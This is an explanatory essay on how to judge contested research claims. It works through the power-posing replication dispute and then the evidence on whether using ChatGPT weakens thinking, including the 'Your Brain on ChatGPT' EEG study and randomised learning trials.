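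### The first author changes her mind

In September 2016 Dana Carney, the first author of the 2010 paper, announced on her website that she no longer believed in power-pose effects. In the full statement, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, she wrote that her team had tested about 25 people, checked the effect on risk-taking, and then added people in three smaller batches, checking each time. If posing did nothing, checking four times would have raised the chance of a significant result from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

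The usual test for the betting result gave p = 0.052, so the team reported a different test that gave 0.05. If one more person in an expansive pose had refused the bet, the p-value would have been about 0.12. People who took the bet learned immediately whether they had won, and winning can raise testosterone. Since more of the expansive-pose group took the bet, the difference in testosterone may have come from winning money.

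The team had also asked many questions about feeling powerful and reported the ones that "worked". Carney called the data "flimsy" and advised other researchers not to study the subject. The Chronicle of Higher Education soon placed the idea on the "scientific ash heap".

Carney's account is strong evidence about the 2010 paper, because she knew things about it that no reader could have known. Her change of mind about power posing adds much less to the general case against it, because she was persuaded mostly by other people's studies, which anyone could read.

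The faults she described are also a poor guide to which results replicated. She said the team chose which questions about feeling powerful to use based on the answers, yet other laboratories have since reproduced the effect on feelings of power. The cortisol result was significant whether or not the team excluded unusual values, but it failed to replicate. The small sample affected every outcome. With 42 people, the team had less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect on feelings as small as the one Ranehill and colleagues found. A critic who cited only the sample size would have been right to distrust the paper, but could not have said which parts of the claim were wrong.

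### The two p-curves

After the failed replication, Carney, Cuddy and Yap published a review of 33 studies in which posture had seemed to have an effect. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) tested whether selective reporting alone could have produced all 33 successes. They used p-curve, a method they had helped invent, which analyzes only significant p-values.

If there is no effect, about a fifth of the p-values below 0.05 should fall in each band of 0.01, such as 0.04 to 0.05. If there is an effect and the studies have 80 percent power, about 72 percent should be below 0.01 and only about 4 percent above 0.04. Leaving failed studies unpublished doesn't change either pattern. Selective analysis tends to produce p-values just under 0.05, so it usually makes a literature look weaker on this test.

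Simmons and Simonsohn could use 24 p-values from the 33 studies. If the effect did not exist, about 12 of these would be expected to fall below 0.025 and about five above 0.04. The actual counts were ten and six. Their best estimate of the studies' average power was 5 percent, the level expected when there is no effect, and they could rule out anything above 14 percent. They noted that a very small effect might still exist, but expected direct replications of these studies to fail.

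They left out feelings of power, which they saw as a check that the poses had been convincing. People who are asked to slouch for two minutes and then rate how powerful they feel can guess what the experimenter expects, a problem known as a demand effect. A separate curve of the seven results on feelings of power leaned towards a real effect (p = 0.051).

Cuddy and two colleagues replied with a p-curve of 55 studies and concluded that there was clear evidence for power posing. Replication Index (2018) quotes the resulting Forbes headline, according to which Cuddy had successfully refuted the criticism.

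Simmons, Simonsohn and their colleague Leif Nelson had already objected in Data Colada's *Outliers* (2017) that four of the 55 studies had suspiciously small p-values. In one, adopting closed postures appeared to lower people's happiness by an average of about 24 points on a scale from 0 to 24, which would mean that everyone began perfectly happy and became completely miserable. In another, physical therapists pushed down on each other's arms, and those being pushed resisted less well when they slouched. The researchers had attributed this to the mechanics of the shoulder.

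These are good reasons to distrust the combined curve, because a few extreme p-values can strongly influence it. But the critics did not report the curve without the four studies, so readers can't tell how much the objection affects the result. All four belonged to a group of studies about emotions and self-evaluation, so removing them should not affect the separate curve for feelings of power, which showed evidence of an effect, or the one for behaviour and hormones, which did not.

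The two teams therefore agreed more than the headlines suggested. Neither found good evidence in its p-curves that posing changes behaviour or hormones, and both found at least some sign that it changes how powerful people say they feel. They disagreed mainly about whether a change in feelings counts as support for power posing. A p-curve passes its test if even one of the studies in it found something real, so a favourable result for 55 studies of many different outcomes is weak evidence about any particular outcome. Morey criticises the method itself in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, and this criticism is a problem for both teams.

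### Which effects survived?

Robert Körner and colleagues published the largest of the later meta-analyses in 2022, covering 88 studies and 9,779 people. FORRT's *Power Posing* says the analysis found that body positions affected what people reported about themselves, with some evidence of effects on behaviour but no reliable effect on physiology.

| Outcome | 2010 study, 42 people | Ranehill and colleagues, 200 people | Later evidence |
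|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling powerful | Increased | Increased (d = 0.34) | Small effect in most studies, possibly part demand effect |
| Testosterone and cortisol | Changed as predicted | No significant effect | No reliable effect |
| Betting on a gamble | Increased | No significant effect | Nine failed experiments by 2022 |
| Other behaviour | Not tested | No significant effect | Positive averages, but signs of selective reporting |

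Even the surviving effect may not support the usual advice. Most of the studies compare an expansive pose with a cramped one, so they can't show whether the expansive pose is better than standing normally. The psychologist Marcus Credé makes this point in *A Negative Effect of a Contractive Pose is not Evidence*. Perhaps slouching makes people feel worse and power posing has no effect.

Studies with a neutral pose have had mixed results. Clearer Thinking's *Power posing* reports a tiny but significant benefit over neutral poses in its own experiment. Pacific Standard's *Power Poses May Not Work After All* describes a study of 247 men who had just won or lost a physical contest. The type of pose had no overall effect on their hormones, risk-taking or feelings of power.

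By Gwern's test, the hormone results matter little to someone about to go into a job interview. Posing for two minutes is free, and a slight lift in confidence may be reason enough to try it. A company that pays for power-posing workshops to increase sales is relying on the poses to change behaviour, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Can 88 studies answer a criticism?

Cuddy still defends the research, arguing in *The State of the Science* that people who call power posing debunked ignore its effect on feelings, which sceptics themselves reproduced. She is right about that. Six preregistered studies, pooled in 2017, supported the effect, and Carney later coauthored an article acknowledging it.

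Cuddy also accepts that the hormone results did not replicate. She adds that commercial laboratories can get very different readings from the same saliva, so neither the original results nor the failed replications can be trusted. Noisy measurements could hide a real effect, but they are not evidence that one exists.

Cuddy's argument is less convincing when she cites the number of studies, participants and meta-analyses to defend effects on behaviour. If a critic says the behavioural studies are small and that researchers mostly published the successes, citing more studies of the same kind doesn't answer the objection. Many of the 88 studies also measured effects on feelings, which the critic may not dispute.

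Lakens (2026), in *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy's Claim*, looked up the papers that Cuddy had cited in a LinkedIn version of this defence. He could not find one paper, on posture and creativity, and suggested that an AI tool might have made up the reference. Losing one paper would hardly change the argument, but Cuddy also misdescribed papers that do exist, which matters more. She cited one as partial evidence that posing affects risk-taking, although it found no such effect. She presented a study of brain activity as encouraging, although the difference it found was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

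Lakens's criticisms vary in importance. Cuddy had cited a preregistered study of 108 German schoolchildren, in which two of four planned tests were significant. Lakens objects that neither result survives a correction for running four tests, but the smaller p-value, 0.013, narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.0125. It would be strange to believe the study at 0.0125 and dismiss it at 0.013.

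Lakens also points out that children who had held an expansive pose for a minute rated their relationship with their teacher more favorably, although they had not interacted with the teacher in the meantime. He concludes that this can only be a demand effect, but a child in a better mood might also think more kindly of a teacher. Either way, the result shows how easily such ratings can shift while the relationship they are supposed to measure stays the same.

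Lakens acknowledges that three bad examples could be cherry-picked, so he also describes a pattern across the papers Cuddy cited, and that pattern matters more than any of the examples. The papers often have small samples and many outcomes, and most of their positive findings come from unplanned analyses. He calculates that a study would need 184 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even the effect on feelings, and effects on behaviour are probably smaller.

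### What online criticism does well

Online critics can be much faster than journals. Data Colada published its first analysis of power posing in May 2015, about six weeks after the failed replication appeared. The journal version came out two years later. Carney used a personal website to publish her account of how her team had handled its data. In the ivermectin and nudge disputes, students, bloggers and other volunteers found serious errors that reviewers and meta-analysts had missed.

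The drawback of speed is that nobody has to check a blog post before it goes online, though some bloggers add their own checks. Data Colada sends drafts to the researchers it criticises and asks them to point out anything inaccurate or unfair. Cuddy replied to the draft about the four outliers but did not dispute any specific point in it. Lakens linked to the preregistrations and data behind several of his criticisms so that readers can check them.

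Corrections usually reach fewer people than the original claim, as the newspaper study by Dumas-Mallet and colleagues showed. Power posing was unusual because the press covered its downfall widely. Even then, readers mostly heard that the idea had been discredited or that Cuddy had been vindicated, without learning which effects had held up.

Researchers miss corrections too. Many of the reviews in the VITALITY study included a trial that a journal had already retracted. A failed replication is easier to overlook than a retraction, because the original paper carries no notice of it. FORRT, the open research group, has preregistered a study of how failed replications affect the later influence of the original claims. The study is part of FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, which also offers a browser extension that shows known replications and retractions next to search results.

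FORRT's Replication Atlas lets anyone look up a paper by title or author. According to *Has this study been replicated?*, it covers more than 4,700 findings and shows each recorded attempt to repeat them, with the passage the outcome was taken from. FORRT warns that an entry is not a verdict on a paper and that coverage is incomplete, so a search may miss a replication that exists. A label such as "failed" or "mixed" also doesn't show which part of a claim held up. Someone who looks up power posing has to read the replications to learn that people felt more powerful but did not behave differently.

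## How would a careful reader judge the claim that using ChatGPT weakens thinking?

Having ChatGPT do a task can leave people worse at doing it alone, though asking it for explanations can leave them knowing more. Nobody has shown that using it does lasting harm to the brain, as headlines often claim. A careful reader can reach these conclusions in six steps, which also work for other claims. The reader first needs to know what the best-known study found and what its critics said.

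### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the participants were students from five universities around Boston and had 20 minutes to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?" Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, 18 could use Google without AI answers, and 18 had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in the same group while wearing a cap of electrodes that picked up tiny voltage changes in the brain. This method, electroencephalography (EEG), shows roughly how closely activity in different brain regions is linked, which researchers call connectivity.

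Brain connectivity was strongest in the people who wrote without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later. Eighteen of the 54 participants returned to write a fourth essay, on a topic they had already written about. About nine of them had used ChatGPT before and now had to write without it. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called the harm from relying on the tool "cognitive debt".

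Popular accounts went much further. Nguyen, in *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use*, wrote that the study had found "AI is rotting our brains". As recently as 2 December 2026, Coirault (2026), in *Cette étude du MIT est accablante*, told French readers that the study was damning and that ChatGPT was making them stupid. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, had already asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "damage". Kosmyna also told Scientific American that the study could not show whether regular chatbot use changes people's thinking long-term.

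The researchers contributed to the misunderstanding, though. They wrote in their abstract that over four months ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Kosmyna told TIME that ChatGPT users "basically didn't integrate any of it into your memory networks". That is a strong conclusion to draw from EEG and a quoting test.

### What the critics found

In the most detailed criticism, *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that this design needs about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The customary standard is a less strict 80 percent. By the same formula, that would take about 100 people, and the 54 who took part gave the researchers roughly an even chance.

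Their objections to the EEG analysis are more serious. The caps had 32 electrodes, and Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the links between them. Even if the tools made no difference, about 50 of those tests would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers say they corrected for this, but don't explain exactly how. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't mean a group's brains were less active overall. In one range of brain-wave frequencies, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more such connections than the group without tools.

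The fourth session has further problems. Stanković and colleagues point out that, according to the results section, people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, but the discussion section has this the other way round. Everyone also returned to a familiar topic with a different tool, so nobody can separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of repeating a topic. The neuroscientist Adam Green made a similar point to Scientific American. He also noted that connectivity rose when people switched to ChatGPT after working without it, which is not what we would expect if the popular claim were true.

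It is also unclear what the EEG measured. The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* suggests that part of the difference could come from typing, since people writing an essay themselves type a lot, while people using ChatGPT mostly read and edit. Kosmyna herself says that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can be a sign of deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's weaknesses are conceptual as well as technical.

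Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Stanković. MIT's website still listed their paper as a preprint in August 2026.

### Step 1: Split the claim into parts

"ChatGPT weakens thinking" can mean at least four different things:

- People make less mental effort while they are using it.
- They remember less of the work they produce with it.
- They are worse at the same kind of task later, when they have to do it alone.
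- It changes their brains in a way that lasts.

Any of these could be true without the others. Someone who adds up a bill with a calculator makes less effort and soon forgets the figures, but may be just as good at arithmetic the next day. The headlines are striking because they suggest effects on later skill and lasting change, but the flagship study mostly measured what happened during the task and in the few minutes after it.

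A careful reader would also ask what ChatGPT is replacing. The Google users relied on an outside tool too, but they could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools, so using a tool does not in itself seem to stop people remembering what they wrote. The ChatGPT users more likely had trouble quoting theirs because they hadn't written many of the sentences.

### Step 2: List the studies that bear on each part

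Most of the other research is about later skill. Some of it is correlational, so it is hard to tell what caused what. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises a study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, and the link was strongest among the young. AI use may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that people said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that this doesn't demonstrate any loss of skill.

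The same paper describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of examinations done without AI afterwards. A fall of a fifth would matter a great deal to patients, but something other than AI may have caused it, such as a change in which patients the doctors examined without AI. The software is also very different from ChatGPT, because it marks suspicious spots on a video and doesn't write or explain anything.

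In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask for AI help in the middle phase. When they later worked without help, those who had asked solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people who found the puzzles hard were presumably more likely to ask.

Randomised trials avoid that problem, and several have found harm. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported a trial in which Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better during practice, then 17 percent worse than the control group in an exam without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert that loss to 0.19 standard deviations, which is about five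 marks in a hundred. A third group, who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but withheld answers, scored about the same as the control group in the exam.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for fraction problems and then took it away. In an experiment with 585 people, those who had used it solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group (d = −0.20, interval −0.36 to −0.03). Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Contractor and Reyes report that those with AI scored substantially worse on a test without it.

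Other trials have found no harm, or a benefit. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without help straight afterwards, the AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead on a second test, and the essays they then wrote without AI were 0.24 better. These later results are less certain, since the interval for the test runs from about −0.01 to 0.44. Some students broke the rules during the first test, though none did during the second, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the gain on the first test to 0.15.

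In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults who had used an AI assistant did no worse once the researchers removed it, and the less educated did slightly better. The follow-up came straight after the main task and didn't require exactly the same skills, so it can't show whether anyone learned something lasting. Contractor and Reyes also mention a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

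The meta-analyses need more checking than the trials. The most favourable one, by Wang and Fan, covered 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning with an effect size of 0.867, which is very large for education. Its journal retracted it in April 2026. According to the *Retraction Note*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic first raised concerns about discrepancies in the analysis, and Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes many mistakes Wang and Fan made in copying data from the studies.

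Another meta-analysis, of 69 studies, reported an effect of 0.7 on "academic performance". *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) objects that this treats doing well while using AI as evidence of learning. Bastani's students did better in practice but worse in the exam, so a meta-analyst could record the trial as a large success or a failure, depending on which result they used. In programming education, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found an effect on learning of only 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. But those studies also differed in whether students could use AI during the test.

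Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials, all of which tested students without AI and had a control group that never used it. The average benefit was 0.19 (0.08 to 0.29). This is the best pooled figure available, but it probably overstates the benefit of AI. Every estimate above 0.34 came from the seven trials with fewer than 200 students, and a plain average over the seven larger trials is only about 0.1. Three of those larger trials included a group with an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot, and the effects in those groups were −0.19, −0.01 and 0.04. The pool also covers only students, so it leaves out the experiments by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin.

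### Step 3: Look for weaknesses the studies share

Nearly all the trials were short, with most lasting between an hour and a few weeks. Few researchers tested people again after a delay, so they could easily have missed a decline in skill that happens over years, or a benefit that takes a school year to build up.

In many of the experiments that found harm, the researchers also took the AI away just before the test. Liu's participants had already shown that they could solve at least one simple fraction problem, and a short session with a chatbot probably didn't make them forget how. They may have done worse because they missed the practice that the control group got, or because they were less willing to struggle without help. Liu and colleagues partly attribute their result to a loss of persistence, although the rise in skipped problems across the whole group was not significant. If a loss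 of persistence explains the worse performance, people might recover after an afternoon without AI.

Most of the studies used models that are now out of date. One of the 14 pooled trials, by Huang and colleagues, used GPT-3.5, while the flagship study and Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o. A newer model can explain a topic better, but it can also do more of the user's work, so it isn't obvious which way the results would shift.

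The participants were mostly students learning something new. Budzyń's doctors are nearly the only evidence here about people who were already skilled, and a doctor who stops practising a skill is in a different position from a student who never learns one. The trials tested fractions, Python or facts about gene editing. Only surveys such as Gerlich's measured "thinking" in general, and they can't show that AI caused the differences they found.

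### Step 4: Find the strongest test of each part

The best evidence on effort comes from outside the laboratory. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, AI made no difference to how long students worked, but most used the full 35 minutes and had little else to do. Students with AI spent about five percentage points less of their time writing and four points more reading and searching.

Students doing homework can stop as soon as they have an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, before and after ChatGPT appeared. According to *PAUSE*'s summary, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot can easily solve, and later did worse on such material under supervision. The study wasn't randomised, but a general fall in students' motivation would also have affected the problems a chatbot can't easily solve.

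The two memory tests had opposite results because they measure different things. In the flagship study, hardly anyone in the ChatGPT group could quote a sentence from their own essay. Contractor and Reyes asked students about the subject of their essay, and those with AI knew more, even though a detector flagged a good deal of their text as AI-generated. Someone who has asked a chatbot to explain gene editing can understand it without remembering the wording of an essay, and for most purposes the understanding is more important.

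The most useful trials of later skill randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Without random assignment, students who ask for explanations may do better only because they are keener. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people towards explanations, hints or note-taking raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78, and in the other two it didn't help. The 0.78 came from a trial with only 95 students, so it is probably too high. In Bastani's trial, hints raised scores by 0.18 compared with unrestricted GPT-4, but only to the level of students who had no AI.

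Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern in students' ChatGPT logs. Students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted first essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. On a test a week later, working alone, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below the control group. The drop is large, but the group contained only about six people, and nobody had assigned them to use ChatGPT that way. Students who mainly asked for explanations still scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group on the test, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

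These differences may help explain why the trials disagree, because a trial's average result depends on how many of its students asked for explanations rather than answers.

Among these studies, the strongest test for lasting change in the brain is the fourth session of the flagship study, which included about nine former ChatGPT users.

### Step 5: Ask which parts the criticism reaches

The criticism of "Your Brain on ChatGPT" removes almost all the support for lasting brain change, because the only evidence for it came from that fourth session. It also greatly weakens the EEG evidence on effort, since typing may explain some of the difference and the number of tests makes the rest hard to trust. It doesn't affect the evidence from homework, which doesn't depend on EEG.

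The finding that the ChatGPT group was worse at quoting their essays holds up. The gap between the groups was too large to blame on a small sample, and it is what one would expect from people who hadn't written the sentences. Stanković and colleagues accept that the ChatGPT group did significantly worse, but they object that reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone has learned anything.

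The criticism of the EEG study doesn't apply to the trials of later skill. Bastani, Liu, and Shen and Tamkin studied other people doing other tasks and used ordinary tests, so a mistake in an EEG analysis can't have affected their results. The weaknesses they might share with the EEG study are the ones in step 3, such as short sessions and the sudden loss of the tool. The BS Detector was sceptical of the paper but worried that people would use its flaws to dismiss the whole field. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* rejects the popular claim in its headline, but calls the alarm over the study understandable and warns that chatbots encourage people to surrender their judgement.

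The same check applies to research favourable to ChatGPT. The retraction of Wang and Fan's paper removes their pooled figure of 0.867, and anyone who relied on it should now be less confident that ChatGPT helps. The retraction doesn't show that the 51 studies were bad, and it doesn't affect the experiment by Contractor and Reyes.

### Step 6: Give each part its own verdict

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Verdict |
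|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort during the task | Students spent less time on homework that AI can do (*Faster Completion, Less Learning*) | Not randomised | Probably true when people can stop early |
| Poorer memory of the work | ChatGPT users could rarely quote their essays (Kosmyna and colleagues), but students with AI knew more about the subject (Contractor and Reyes) | Few direct tests, and one of them fixed the study time | True of the wording, doubtful for the subject |
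| Poorer unaided skill later | Trials that randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI (Contractor and Reyes) | Short, mostly with students, and not all in agreement | Probably true when AI supplies the answers, not true in general |
| Lasting change in the brain | Nine or so former ChatGPT users in one session (Kosmyna and colleagues) | Tiny sample and repeated topics | Unknown |

A verdict is more useful if the reader can say what evidence would change it. To test the effect on effort, a trial could let students with and without AI stop whenever they liked and measure how long they worked. If both groups worked equally long, the fall in homework time would need another explanation. To interpret the EEG difference, researchers could add a group that copies out a finished essay. If the copiers' brain connectivity matched that of people writing their own essays, the difference in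 the flagship study would mostly reflect typing.

The judgment that the claim is doubtful for memory depends on an experiment in which everyone studied for about the same time. In a larger trial with ordinary homework, students who used AI might know less about the subject a month later. The popular claim would then be right about memory in the way that matters to a teacher, even if an hour of study with AI teaches more than an hour without it.

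Further trials could strengthen or weaken the claim that AI use harms skill. Researchers could assign students for a year to unrestricted AI, AI that only gives hints, or no AI, then test them all without it at the end of the year and again a few weeks later. If the unrestricted group did worse on the first test but caught up by the second, they would have lost a habit of persisting, not the skill itself. If they were still behind, the case for real harm would be much stronger. Colonoscopy clinics could run a similar trial by randomly choosing when each doctor starts using AI, so that a general change in patients or equipment couldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI.

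To show lasting change in the brain, researchers would need to record brain activity in hundreds of people before and after months of assigned ChatGPT use, then again after months without it. They would also need to show that any remaining difference was associated with worse performance, because brains change whenever people learn, including when they learn to use a new tool.
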